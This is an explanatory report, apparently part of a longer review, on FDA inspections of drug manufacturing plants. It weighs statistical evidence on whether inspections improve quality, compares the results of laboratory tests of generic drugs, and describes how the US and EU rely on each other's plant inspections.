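Thakur's stronger objection is that exemptions weaken deterrence. A manufacturer that expects one can accept the risk of getting caught as part of doing business, and the more of the market it supplies, the safer it is. He wants the government to prosecute people who fabricate or destroy data, and to consider requiring foreign manufacturers to have a responsible officer living in the United States. The authorities could then punish a person while the plant kept running under closer supervision. But these measures would not create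 spare capacity. According to US Pharmacopeia figures that Thakur cites, more than half of the sterile injections in shortage in 2024 cost pharmacies less than $5, which gives companies little reason to maintain a second factory.

### How the faults came to light

Patients' illnesses revealed the heparin contamination, an employee exposed the fraud at Ranbaxy, and a customer's complaint led to the discovery of contamination in valsartan. Inspectors made the crucial discovery themselves only at Intas. In every case, the FDA depended heavily on information that companies produced. Employees at Ranbaxy and Intas falsified or destroyed records, but even honest records would not have revealed the adulterant in heparin, because the standard test could not detect it. Evidence from outside the usual records helped, whether it came from a new laboratory method, an insider or a skeptical customer.

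Like accident reports, these cases leave out the inspections that worked. If a manager replaces a worn filter because inspectors are coming, the repair doesn't appear in court records. The cases also cannot show how often inspectors miss fraud, since nobody knows how many plants falsify data without getting caught. Some of the failures reflect a lack of inspections rather than bad ones. In fiscal year 2007, as contaminated heparin was entering the American supply, the FDA inspected only 8 percent of foreign drug plants, according to GAO (2011).

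## Statistical studies of whether inspections improve quality

Researchers have matched thousands of inspections with what happened at the plants afterwards. Some have asked whether inspection results predict later quality, others whether inspections improve it, and others whether it matters how inspectors work. These questions can have different answers. Inspectors might reliably identify the bad plants without making any of them better. Or every plant might clean up before a visit, in which case inspections would improve quality, but the results would predict nothing because nearly all of them would be good.

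### The problem of selection

The share of FDA drug inspections that ended in the worst result, official action indicated (OAI), rose from 13 percent in fiscal year 2019 to 30 percent in 2021, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). This rise doesn't show that plants got worse, because during the pandemic the FDA cut its inspections from 1,671 to 365 and kept mainly the urgent ones, such as visits that followed complaints. The number of OAI results fell from about 217 to about 110. *FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023) found that the plants the FDA inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely as the others to have a history of objectionable conditions, according to Eglovitch's *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (2023).

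Selection can also make results look good. In 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day inspections at facilities it chose by risk, with help from AI. By late April it had completed about 46, and most ended with no action indicated. FDA Law Blog's *One Day at a Time* (2026) points out that the AI may have sorted facilities well, or low-risk facilities may simply have few problems. One day may also be too short to find much.

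Researchers try to correct for selection by comparing plants with similar histories, or the same plant at different times. Neither method fully works, because the FDA often knows things about a plant that are not in the data. If an employee's complaint brings inspectors to a plant a month before a recall that would have happened anyway, the inspection will seem to have predicted the recall, or even caused it.

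### Predicting recalls

The best evidence on whether inspections predict later quality comes from medical devices, which the FDA also regulates. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used the results of 4,767 FDA inspections at 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006, along with 2,863 recalls. It estimated how a plant's risk of a recall at any given time depended on its latest inspection result, allowing for its recent recalls, its number of products and the kind of devices it made.

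In one version of their model, plants with the best inspection result had about a third less risk of a recall than plants with the worst result, an OAI, and plants with the middle result had about a quarter less. Inspectors were therefore detecting real differences in risk, but passing an inspection was far from a guarantee against a recall.

Inspection results were less reliable when the investigator had visited the plant before. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after the second and 57 percent higher after the third, whatever the inspection result. The 57 percent figure is based on much less evidence, since the data include only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

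Siemsen suggested that investigators and plant managers become familiar with one another, which lets the plant relax its standards. Consistent with this, Ball and colleagues found that the risk of a recall rose when the same investigator made consecutive visits, but not when someone else had inspected the plant in between. Returning investigators were also about as likely as new ones to give an OAI, even though their plants went on to have more recalls, so these investigators may have been overlooking problems.

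However, the FDA did not assign investigators at random, and it may send someone back to a plant because that person already knows its problems. The researchers checked for this and found that a plant's previous result did not predict how often the same investigator had been there. This weakens the objection, but an investigator can have worries about a plant that don't show up in its grade.

According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), the FDA could prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20 percent, by never sending an investigator to the same plant twice, at a cost of $800,000 in extra travel. The researchers projected this reduction from their model rather than observing it. The projection assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, and that investigators lose little by never getting to know a plant. For drug plants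 abroad, rotation would also require more people. In June 2024 the FDA had three drug investigators stationed in India and two in China, with 11 other posts vacant, though staff based in the United States make most of the foreign visits.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality. Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* reported that Ball preferred them to counts of violations in 2017 because they are "hard to manipulate". But in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025), Ball said that companies have some discretion over drug recalls. If the same is true of devices, a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. An inspection can also cause a recall directly. GAO describes one that found possible cross-contamination and led to the recall of several products. Bad inspection results may therefore be linked to recalls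 partly because inspectors find defects, rather than predict them.

### Decline between visits

*Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) tested whether drug plants around the world become careless between FDA inspections and recover after them. Plants tended to follow their quality procedures less closely as time passed, some declining much faster than others, and inspections halted the decline. Mergers seemed to make things worse, which Anand attributed to power struggles and workers' fears for their jobs, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*. But when a healthier company bought a weaker one, the weaker one often improved.

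Cuddy and colleagues found a similar relationship in data from 2012 to 2022. The more time had passed since a plant's last inspection, the less well it complied with the rules.

Both groups had to judge compliance by what inspectors found when they returned. After a long gap, an inspector has more records to examine and may find more violations even if the plant is no worse. The FDA also doesn't choose the gaps at random. If it returns sooner to plants it distrusts, the plants with long gaps were better to begin with, and compliance declines more steeply than the data show. But part of the measured decline comes from differences between plants if the FDA waits longest to visit those that are remote and poorly run.

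The pandemic should have provided a better test, because the FDA stopped most visits for reasons unrelated to the plants' quality. By Cuddy and colleagues' count, the agency still made 79 percent fewer foreign inspections and 35 percent fewer domestic ones in 2022 than in 2019, with no matching fall in manufacturing or imports. To use this test, researchers would need a measure of quality other than inspection results, which don't exist for plants that inspectors did not visit. Ridley told Duke University's Fuqua School of Business that inspections are not a panacea, and that testing more drugs would be one of the best ways to hold manufacturers accountable.

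### Evidence from workplace safety

Research on workplace safety gets closer to showing cause and effect. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a cutoff to decide which workplaces to target for planned inspections. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, so a sudden difference in their later injuries is likely due to the inspections.

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* uses this method. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a planned inspection by 22.7 percentage points. An inspection led to an estimated drop of about 1.8 injury cases per 100 full-time workers, or roughly 20 percent, counting only injuries serious enough to keep people off work or restrict what they could do there. The estimate applies to workplaces near the cutoff, and the injury figures came from employers, who might report fewer injuries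 after an inspection even if the actual number had not fallen.

Gray and Jones studied repeated OSHA health inspections at manufacturing plants and found that the first inspection had the strongest effect. If the same is true of drug plants, the FDA would gain more by inspecting plants it has never visited than by reinspecting others. But inspections could affect drug quality quite differently, because nobody at a pharmacy can see that a tablet is contaminated, whereas a factory owner can often see a missing guard rail and workers have a reason to complain about it.

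### Inspections and shortages

Regulators also worry that a harsh inspection will cause a shortage, as happened after the FDA's visit to Intas. Endpoints News' *Califf lays out drug shortage landscape* reports that the FDA under former commissioner Robert Califf was concerned that inspecting generic drug plants abroad could worsen shortages if it halted production. A 2016 GAO report found that plants with an OAI tended to develop shortages soon afterwards. *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity* (Stomberg, 2016) found that shortage rates were related to FDA inspections and citations, though Stomberg advised caution because other factors also affect shortages.

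Badly run plants are likely to have both bad inspection results and production breakdowns, so bad results can be associated with shortages even if inspections don't cause them. Wang, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, tried to separate the effect of inspections from that of bad management by using *instrumental variables*, which affect the inspection result but have no other connection with shortages. Suppose, for illustration, that some investigators are stricter than others and are assigned to plants by chance. Some plants would then receive an OAI only because their investigator was strict, and a researcher could compare their later shortages with those of similar plants that had a lenient investigator.

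Wang and her colleagues analyzed about 20 years of inspection records and found the opposite of what GAO had reported. Koon (2025), in *Study*, reports that plants with an OAI were 96.4 percent less likely to have a shortage in the next 12 months, and plants with the middle result 77.2 percent less likely. Wang's explanation is that a plant required to fix its quality problems also makes its production more reliable.

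That is plausible, but 96.4 percent is a remarkably large effect. It is hard to believe that an OAI almost eliminates shortages, since it can lead the FDA to block a plant's exports. The method also assumes that the instrument affects shortages in no other way, which the data can't fully test. Socal's *Global production of APIs experiencing US drug shortages* describes a simpler comparison of plants that make active ingredients. Plants whose ingredients were in shortage did not differ from others in when the FDA had last inspected them or whether they had received a warning letter.

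Shortages are an imperfect measure of poor quality. An FDA task force attributed 62 percent of shortages from 2013 to 2017 to quality problems, but a plant can also supply bad tablets for years without causing a shortage. Wang and her colleagues' result is some reason for inspectors not to soften their grades for fear of shortages, but it is only indirect evidence that inspections make medicines better.

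### Announced and unannounced visits

In March 2022 the FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India and China, where it had traditionally given plants weeks or months of notice. In a 2025 working paper, Zachary Wright, Ball and two colleagues used data from the Indian part of the pilot to compare the results of unannounced inspections with those of earlier, announced inspections at the same plants. Ball told the Senate committee that the odds of an OAI were nearly 250 percent higher on the unannounced visits.

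A 250 percent increase in the odds of an OAI raises its probability by an amount that depends on the starting rate. If 10 percent of announced visits end in an OAI (an assumed figure), the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. A 250 percent increase multiplies the odds by 3.5, to about 0.39, which is a probability of about 28 percent (0.39 divided by 1.39). Inspectors would then find serious problems almost three times as often on unannounced visits. If the starting figure were 20 percent, the same increase in odds would raise it to about 47 percent.

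Comparing each plant with itself rules out lasting differences between plants. But the unannounced visits also came later, and many followed the long break in inspections during the pandemic. If plants decline between visits, inspectors would have found more problems in 2022 or 2023 even with plenty of notice. For safety reasons, the FDA also decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit in the pilot, whereas most earlier inspections had only one, and two people can examine more than one can. Surprise probably accounts for some of the increase, since a manager with two months' notice has time to tidy up or hide records, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

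The working paper also found more serious adverse events with drugs from Indian plants inspected with advance notice than with drugs from matched American plants inspected without it. This comparison is weaker because the plants differ in country as well as in how the FDA inspects them.

The FDA designed its pilot of unannounced inspections in India and China as a controlled comparison. According to GAO, the agency plans about 250 unannounced inspections and about 250 announced ones across the two countries. Plants get at least eight weeks' notice of an announced inspection and at most 72 hours' notice of an unannounced one, sometimes less than an hour. By May 2024 the FDA had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. It will compare findings, costs and investigators' experiences. In the first phase, inspectors twice arrived to find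 another country's regulator already there, and one plant had gone out of business.

By March 2026 the FDA had completed about 62 percent of the planned inspections, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA official* (2026). It changed its policy before it had the final results. In May 2025 it said that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, according to *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), and by 2026 most visits by its offices in India and China were unannounced. The change is understandable, since the case for surprise is strong and the extra cost is fairly small, but it could spoil the comparison. Plants that expect a surprise visit may behave differently even when they get notice, and the FDA may have few announced visits left to compare.

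Even a perfect result from the pilot would mainly show that inspectors find more problems when they arrive unannounced. Researchers would need separate evidence to tell whether plants then fix those problems and whether their medicines improve.

### Generic drugs from India and the United States

If two factories make equivalent drugs under the same product rules but one drug harms more patients, the cause may be something other than the approved design. In Joon Noh, Ball and colleagues looked for such differences among 2,443 generic drugs in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025). They took manufacturing plant codes from drug labels and linked the drugs to reports in the FDA's adverse event database. They counted only the most serious outcomes, including hospitalization, disability and death.

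The researchers matched drugs that had the same active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and route into the body. Drugs from India had 54 percent more serious events than their American equivalents after the researchers allowed for sales and other factors, according to the Kelley School of Business. Older drugs accounted for most of the difference. The researchers suggest that competition drives down the price of older drugs and gives companies more reason to cut corners.

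Strictly speaking, the 54 percent figure compares drugs from emerging economies with drugs from advanced ones. India made 93 percent of the emerging-economy drugs, and the United States made 81 percent of the advanced-economy drugs, according to Counterview (2025).

Adverse event reports are flawed because many people never report a bad reaction, and those who do may blame the wrong drug. Ball correctly argues that if these faults were random, they would tend to hide a difference between countries rather than create one. Prejudice against Indian drugs probably can't explain the result either, because most patients and doctors don't know where a generic drug comes from. But the faults may not be random. Some companies may be more thorough than others in passing on complaints, and hospitals that buy the cheapest drugs may have sicker patients. Generics that match on all three characteristics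 can also differ in their inactive ingredients, so some of the gap could come from design rather than manufacturing.

Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks* reports that Australia's medicines regulator, when asked about the study, replied that its processes differ from the FDA's. That difference could mean the finding doesn't apply to Australian patients, but it doesn't make the finding incorrect. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Study co-authored by IU researcher* reports that John Gray, one of the researchers, stressed that India has some good manufacturers and the United States has some bad ones.

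Other data on location are mixed. *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages* (Galdin, 2024) found that drugs whose production had moved to Asia were 56 percent more likely to face shortages than drugs made in the United States. *Quality of medicines* describes 255 foreign inspections by Brazil's regulator in 2015 and 2016. The regulator found 6 of 39 Indian plants unsatisfactory, compared with 4 of 37 American plants and 6 of 23 French ones. These samples are too small to rank the countries, but they show no sign of a large gap between India and the United States.

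If the gap that Noh and colleagues found is real, approving the same kind of product does not ensure that factories make it equally well, which is a reason to check the factory too. But inspections might not close the gap, because Indian and American plants also differ in wages, suppliers and equipment. Ball's main proposal is to put a quality rating and the country of manufacture on each drug's label. In an experiment he and colleagues ran with thousands of people, consumers and pharmacists preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. Ball suggests that the FDA could base the stars on its existing risk scores. Those scores depend partly on past inspections, so a rating could be misleading if plants had time to prepare for the inspections.

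### Audits of airlines

The closest counterpart in aviation is the safety audit run by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association. IATA has reported lower accident rates for airlines on its audit register than for other airlines. But IATA requires its members to pass the audit, and non-members choose whether to apply. An airline with modern aircraft, well-trained pilots and a strict national regulator is more likely to pass, and would probably have fewer accidents even without the audit.

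A fairer test would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit, but accidents are too rare for this to work well. When the international panel reviewed the 737 MAX, the worldwide rate was one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would have a fatal crash about once every 12 to 15 years. Researchers could count less serious incidents instead, but an audit may encourage staff to report more of them, which would make a safer airline look worse.

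### The state of the research

A recent literature review is of limited help. *The management of good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections* (Al Azawei, Loughrey and colleagues, 2025) found 14 academic papers that met its criteria, eight of them about India. One failed the initial quality screening. The reviewers rated seven of the other 13 as low quality, four as moderate, one as good and one as excellent.

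However, they were looking for advice on how to prepare for inspections, conduct them and follow them up. They searched two medical databases for qualitative research. Most statistical studies of inspections appear in business and operations journals, so the low ratings are weak evidence about those studies.

Another weakness of the statistical studies is that a small group of researchers wrote many of them. Ball worked on the studies of device recalls, shortages, unannounced visits and generic drugs. Gray worked on three studies, and Siemsen and Anand on two each. They have more experience with FDA data than almost anyone, and Ball spent 11 years as a manager in regulated companies. But if they share a mistaken assumption about how the FDA chooses or grades plants, it could affect several results. Cuddy and colleagues' finding is useful partly because it comes from a separate group.

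### An experiment that could settle the question

The FDA ranks plants by risk and inspects as many as its staff can manage. Researchers could estimate the effect of inspections by comparing plants that just made the list with plants that just missed it, as economists did with OSHA's cutoff. Such a study would cost little, but it would show the effect only on plants of middling priority.

A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. The FDA would keep inspecting the riskiest plants and responding to complaints everywhere, but it would choose at random which of the other plants to visit that year. Researchers would then buy medicines made by the visited and unvisited plants in the lottery and send them to laboratories that didn't know which group each came from. This would measure quality the same way whether or not an inspector had visited. The FDA already leaves most plants unvisited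 in any given year, so a lottery would not deprive patients of much protection.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of plants sell a seriously defective product in a year, and a visit reduces this to 5 percent. Researchers would need about 430 plants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If a visit reduced the figure only to 7 percent, they would need about 1,350 in each group. The trial alone would then require more visits than the 1,248 surveillance and for-cause inspections the FDA carried out in fiscal year 2025. The agency could also randomly choose which plants get advance notice and which investigators go where, as long as it sent the same number of people to each plant.

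Even this trial would miss part of the effect of inspections. A manager who knows that inspectors might come has a reason to keep the plant in order even in years when they don't. Both groups would benefit from that threat, so the trial would measure only what an actual visit adds. To measure the effect of the threat, the FDA could tell some companies, chosen at random, that it will inspect their plants more often than usual, and researchers could test whether their medicines improve before the inspectors arrive.

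## Laboratory tests of medicines already on the market

If a laboratory could buy tablets from a pharmacy and cheaply find every fault in them, regulators would have much less reason to inspect the plant that made them. The FDA's tests of medicines on sale have found few faults. Laboratories working for the military, a hospital and a news organization have found more, though they often looked for different faults.

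### The FDA's tests

In a survey published in 2020, the FDA tested 252 samples of tablets and capsules that it considered difficult to make, based on past recalls, complaints and reported defects. The samples covered 17 active ingredients and 46 manufacturers, and 217 were generics. FDA staff measured how much active ingredient each sample contained and how well it dissolved, and every sample met US standards. If staff had picked the samples at random, this result would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1.2 percent of such products fail these tests. They instead picked drugs with a history of problems, which makes the result more impressive. But they had collected all the samples by the end of 2015, and they did not test for impurities.

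The FDA has reported fewer than 650 tests under its regular testing program since 2018, including just over 50 in 2024, and about 94 percent of the samples passed, according to *How The FDA Relies On Trust Over Testing For 90% Of Prescriptions* (Cenziper and Rose, 2026). The FDA's catalogue contains about 18,800 approved drug applications, so testing each product once at the 2024 pace would take more than 300 years. The FDA says it chooses samples because of concerns about safety, effectiveness or quality, so the failure rate for drugs in general may be lower than the roughly 6 percent in these tests.

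The FDA has also funded searches for particular contaminants in over-the-counter medicines. Its quality report for fiscal year 2025 describes tests of 189 aerosol products, such as sunscreens and antiperspirants, for the carcinogen benzene. The highest level found was 1 part per million, below the usual limit of 2. A survey of more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products found none with unsafe levels of diethylene glycol, an industrial solvent that has killed children in several other countries.

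The FDA has a stake in test results even though it doesn't sell tests, because bad results would reflect poorly on its approvals and inspections. When the Defense Department proposed a testing project in 2023, FDA officials questioned the project's methods and the choice of laboratory. One official also warned that the department's concerns could "undermine confidence in the drug supply", according to a transcript that Cenziper and Rose obtained.

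### Tests outside the FDA

Military doctors worried that some generics weren't working properly, so the Defense Department commissioned Valisure, a private laboratory in Connecticut, to test more than 40 essential drugs. Valisure buys the drugs from wholesalers, looks for carcinogens, bacterial toxins and toxic elements such as lead, and measures dosage and dissolution. A panel of experts then rates each product green, yellow or red, with red meaning major quality concerns.

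In *Substandard Generic Drugs*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2026, the physicians Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann reported results for 13 of the drugs. Of 228 products, 73 percent were green, 12 percent yellow and 15 percent red. The panel gave a red rating to 4 of 12 versions of tacrolimus, which stops transplant patients from rejecting their organs, but to only 1 of 21 versions of the antibiotic vancomycin. By June, Valisure had covered 359 suppliers of 25 drugs, and the share rated red was again 15 percent, its co-founder Clark-Joseph told the Senate aging committee in *Poisoned Pills* (2026).

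Valisure has a commercial interest in these results because its business is testing and certifying drugs. The health system Kaiser Permanente already refuses to buy certain generics unless a laboratory of its choice has certified them. Clark-Joseph asked the senators to support a bill that would build the project's quality measures into military purchasing. Schulman, a professor at Stanford, has written several papers with Valisure's chief executive. One reported that 7 of 15 immediate-release versions of methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder, exceeded the FDA's safety threshold for nitrosamines, the family of chemicals that includes the contaminant in valsartan. Because of these ties, the results need confirmation. The military project provides some, since other laboratories retested the products that Valisure suspected were red.

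Cenziper and Rose report that their news organization, ProPublica, also hired Valisure to test 11 samples of three common drugs, and that most passed. Intas's version of the antidepressant bupropion and Teva's version of the heart drug metoprolol dissolved more slowly than the brand-name drugs. Intas said its product was safe and equivalent to the brand. Eleven samples are too few to show how common such problems are across the market. With two problems in 11 samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

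The University of Kentucky's hospital screens injectable drugs but does not sell tests. Its chemist, Robert Lodder, uses a spectrophotometer to record how samples absorb light, and looks for batches that differ from the usual pattern. Since 2020 his team has screened hundreds of thousands of samples of about 350 drugs, for less than 0.01 percent of the pharmacy's drug budget. About 10 percent of the drugs failed the first screening. Lodder cleared some after a second look, but was worried enough about 20 to report them to the FDA. The method is cheap because it only flags differences, and someone still has to find out whether an unusual batch is harmful.

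### Why the results differ

The FDA found no failures in 252 samples, while the military project gave red ratings to 35 of 228. Chance can't explain that gap, and the choice of drugs doesn't explain it well either. The FDA sought out drugs with a history of problems, so one would expect it to find more faults than the military project, which chose drugs because they were essential and tried to test every available supplier.

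Most of the difference probably comes from the tests and the standards. Valisure's summary of the project says the ratings are not intended to measure compliance with FDA rules, so a product rated red may be legal. For seven of the 13 drugs that Schulman and Kellermann list, the main concern was a toxic element such as lead or arsenic, and those seven account for 17 of the 35 red ratings. The FDA did not test its 252 samples for toxic elements.

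Two laboratories that test how a tablet dissolves may be trying to answer different questions. All 252 of the FDA's samples were immediate-release products, while the bupropion and metoprolol that ProPublica tested are meant to dissolve slowly over many hours, which is harder to get right. ProPublica also compared each generic with the brand-name drug, and a generic can stay within its own approved limits but still dissolve at a noticeably different speed from the brand. The FDA has reported only one test of Intas's bupropion since it banned other drugs from the same factory in 2023. The sample passed, and both that result and ProPublica's could be correct.

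It is often unclear how much the extra faults matter to patients. A group that includes both of Valisure's founders put the cost of low-quality generics at $18.4 billion in 2024, but extrapolated from studies of four chronic diseases. The evidence on tacrolimus is more direct. After years of complaints, the FDA announced in 2023 that Intas's version might not have the same effect as the brand-name drug. Clark-Joseph told the Senate that the FDA had needed 11 years and a clinical study to reach this conclusion, and that Valisure's chemists had effectively reached it within weeks by finding that the drug dissolved too quickly.

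Something similar happened with an earlier version of bupropion that Teva sold. A drug safety campaigner had it tested and alerted the FDA in 2007, and in 2012 the agency announced that it was not equivalent to the brand-name drug. In cases like these, the factory may have followed the approved recipe exactly, and the regulator may have been wrong to approve it. Tests of finished products can therefore expose a bad approval as well as a bad plant, but the result alone doesn't show which is to blame.

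A drug can also deteriorate or become contaminated after it leaves the plant. In a small check, the FDA tested 15 products that other companies had repackaged into blister packs and found no sign that repackaging significantly affected quality, according to an FDA bulletin.

### Rare defects and bad batches

If 1 tablet in 1,000 is defective and the laboratory recognizes every defective tablet it tests, testing a random sample of 30 tablets will miss the fault about 97 percent of the time (0.999 to the 30th power). In its survey, the FDA tested 30 tablets from each batch for dosage and at least 12 for dissolution.

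| Share of tablets that are defective | Chance that 12 tablets include none | Chance that 30 tablets include none | Tablets needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28% | 4% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 74% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 2,995 |

A defect in 1 tablet in 1,000 matters, because a pharmacy chain that sells 10 million of the tablets a year will sell 10,000 defective ones.

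But many serious faults affect a whole batch. If a supplier delivers a contaminated ingredient, or the company's formula makes every capsule dissolve too fast, a laboratory may need to test only a few pills to find the problem, as long as they come from a bad batch. The FDA tried to get at least three batches of each product. If 1 batch in 20 is bad, three batches chosen at random will all be good about 86 percent of the time.

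A larger sample doesn't help if the laboratory uses the wrong test, as happened with heparin and valsartan.

### Good samples from badly run plants

In fiscal year 2025, 18 percent of the FDA's inspections of drug plants ended in the worst result, yet nearly all of the agency's market samples pass. Both can be true because most tablets from a plant that breaks the manufacturing rules may still be fine, even though the plant is more likely to make bad ones. The plant also tests its own batches and should throw out the ones that fail, so a laboratory that buys from a pharmacy tests only the batches the company released. If the company's tests are honest, a badly run plant may make many bad batches but sell few of them.

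Ren, Wang and Sun (2020), in *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions*, argue that an inspector is more likely than a laboratory to discover drugs from a poorly controlled process, because the tested sample may by chance contain no bad pills. They also asked 204 people responsible for releasing medicines in China about two hypothetical batches that had passed their tests but were made in breach of the manufacturing rules. For the first batch, staff had departed from the approved mixing process and fabricated the record. For the second, they had used a new machine without first checking that it worked properly. Respondents were less inclined to reject the second batch. They might act differently at work, but their answers suggest that a good test result can make it easier to overlook a weak process.

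The tests of the FDA's 252 samples measured how much the results varied as well as whether each sample passed, and this variation provides some evidence about the plants that made the tablets. Manufacturers with more consistent dissolution later filed an average of 0.22 defect reports per product, compared with 2.1 for the others. Eleven manufacturers fell below a common industrial benchmark for consistency, and four of those later received FDA warning letters about the reliability of their data. The warning letters are only weak evidence without the corresponding figure for the other 35 manufacturers, but the defect reports suggest that laboratories lose useful information when they report only a pass or a fail.

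FDA officials see all this as a sign that the system works. FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026), by two senior officials, says that anecdotes about bad generics can omit important context, including the agency's oversight of the plants. Woodcock, who used to head FDA's drug center, told ProPublica that a "huge, huge majority" of drugs are fine and that random testing is the wrong way to maintain quality. She prefers training and better manufacturing.

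Critics think the FDA can't know this without testing more. Albinus D'Sa, a chemist who was deputy director of the agency's India office, says that an inspection covers a plant at only one point in time and that regular testing would give an objective measure. Schulman and Kellermann argue that publishing quality scores would improve drugs faster than occasional inspections, because buyers could reward the best manufacturers. Valisure found no link between price and quality among versions of potassium chloride, so buyers might not have to pay more for better quality. Schulman and Kellermann don't see testing as a replacement for inspection, though, since they also want the FDA to use test results to decide which plants to inspect first.

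Both sides can also cite the same recalls as evidence. The Indian company Sun Pharma has recalled its bupropion at least six times since 2016 because it wasn't dissolving correctly. Douglas Throckmorton, a former FDA official, said one could see this as a company doing the monitoring it should. But the repeated recalls also show that the company hadn't fixed the cause. The FDA reported no tests of the drug during those years, and in December 2022 it banned the factory from exporting most of its drugs to the United States.

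Both sides, including Schulman and Kellermann, say that most generics are safe. They disagree about perhaps 5 to 15 percent of products, and about whether the faults in them harm anyone. The study that found more serious adverse events with generics from India supports the critics, as does Valisure's finding of higher average contamination in certain drugs made in India and China. But John Gray, one of that study's researchers, has since written a paper with Valisure's founders, so the two findings are not entirely independent. In the FDA's survey, American plants were no more consistent than Indian ones for some of the generics.

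The FDA may soon have better data. In November 2026 it announced that it would test more drugs, buying them from pharmacies and wholesalers, and publish the results (Roy, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*, 2026). It did not say how many drugs it would test or how it would choose them. NCPA, an association of community pharmacists, asks in *Unanswered questions on FDA sampling program* (2026) whether the program covers prescription drugs at all and how much notice sellers will get. If the FDA buys products at random, it could compare the results with inspection records and learn whether plants that fail inspections sell worse medicines. If it buys mainly drugs it already suspects, it will probably catch more bad ones but learn little from the failure rate about the rest of the market.

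## How regulators rely on each other's findings

A tablet sold in Ohio may come from a plant near Milan, and a Canadian airline may fly a jet built near Seattle. The regulator in the buyer's country can inspect the plant or review the jet on its own, or it can rely on the findings of the regulator in the maker's country.

A regulator can accept a foreign finding about a product, for example that a jet's design is safe, or about an organization, for example that a plant follows good manufacturing practice. It can also judge that a foreign regulator is competent and then accept that regulator's work within agreed limits. American and European medicines regulators rely on each other's plant inspections but still approve drugs separately. Aviation regulators also rely on each other's design approvals, usually after a lighter review of their own.

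### Sharing plant inspections

In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognize each other's inspections of drug plants, but they never fully put that part of the agreement into practice. They tried again in 2017. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Decision on determining the Union position* (2017) sets out the new terms, which required each side to assess the other's regulators before relying on their inspections.

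The EU had to assess only the FDA, but the FDA had to assess an authority in every EU country, because national authorities carry out Europe's inspections. It considered whether each one had the legal power to inspect, managed conflicts of interest, employed enough trained inspectors and could act against a substandard plant. Each authority sent the FDA four inspection reports, training files for the inspectors who wrote them, and a list of its plants. It also sent the results of an audit, including a real inspection, that the FDA had been invited to observe. The FDA could therefore judge how the inspectors worked as well as what their rules required. It did not require them to follow the same procedures as its own staff.

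The United States and the European Union began relying on each other's findings in November 2017, once the FDA had recognized eight European authorities, the minimum their agreement required. The FDA recognized the last remaining authority, Slovakia's, on July 11, 2019, four days before a deadline after which the agreement could have lapsed.

The FDA recognizes some authorities only partially. According to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency does not rely on Malta's inspections of plants that make sterile drugs. It relies on Slovakia's inspections only for plants that are each dedicated to a single chemically synthesized active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth.

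The agreement covers most finished medicines, active ingredients and many biotechnology products. The two sides added veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the authorities responsible for them in May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The agreement still excludes human vaccines, products made from blood plasma, and gene and cell therapies, so regulators have kept their own inspectors for several kinds of product that are hard to judge by laboratory tests alone.

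Accepting an inspection report means relying on its "factual findings". If Italian inspectors report that a plant skipped a cleaning step, the FDA can accept that this happened and still decide for itself how serious it is. Either side can reject a report if it seems inconsistent or inadequate, or if defective products turn up, but it has to explain why. It can also inspect the plant itself, though this is meant to be exceptional, and it can suspend its recognition of the authority. Recognized European authorities must undergo an audit every five or six years.

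The FDA and European regulators still approve drugs separately. A company that wants to sell a blood-pressure tablet in both markets has to submit its trial results to both, and they can reach different decisions. But if the application lists a manufacturing plant near Milan, the FDA may be able to use an Italian inspection instead of sending its own staff. Inspectors on both sides check much the same things at a plant, whereas approving a drug also involves weighing its benefits against its risks.

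Since July 2019 the agreement has also let European importers skip the usual retesting of each batch if it was made and tested in the United States and comes with a certificate from the manufacturer. Europe gave up this laboratory test of the product partly because it trusts the FDA to supervise the plant.

The United Kingdom's authority was among the first eight that the FDA recognized. After leaving the EU, the country needed its own agreement with the United States, which took effect in 2021. A similar agreement between the United States and Switzerland followed in 2023.

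### Visits saved

RAPS (2017) reported that the 2017 agreement would let regulators give more attention to parts of the world where the risk may be greater. In fiscal year 2025, foreign regulators supplied about a tenth of the FDA's surveillance and for-cause inspection results from outside the United States. That share is only a rough guide to the inspections saved. The true saving could be larger, because the FDA may also leave a well-supervised European plant off its schedule without classifying any inspection report.

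It is less clear whether the FDA has used the saved time to inspect riskier plants. Almost all the growth in its own inspections that year was in the United States, and many of its posts in India and China were vacant in 2024. The FDA may still struggle to fill those posts even if it sends fewer inspectors to Europe.

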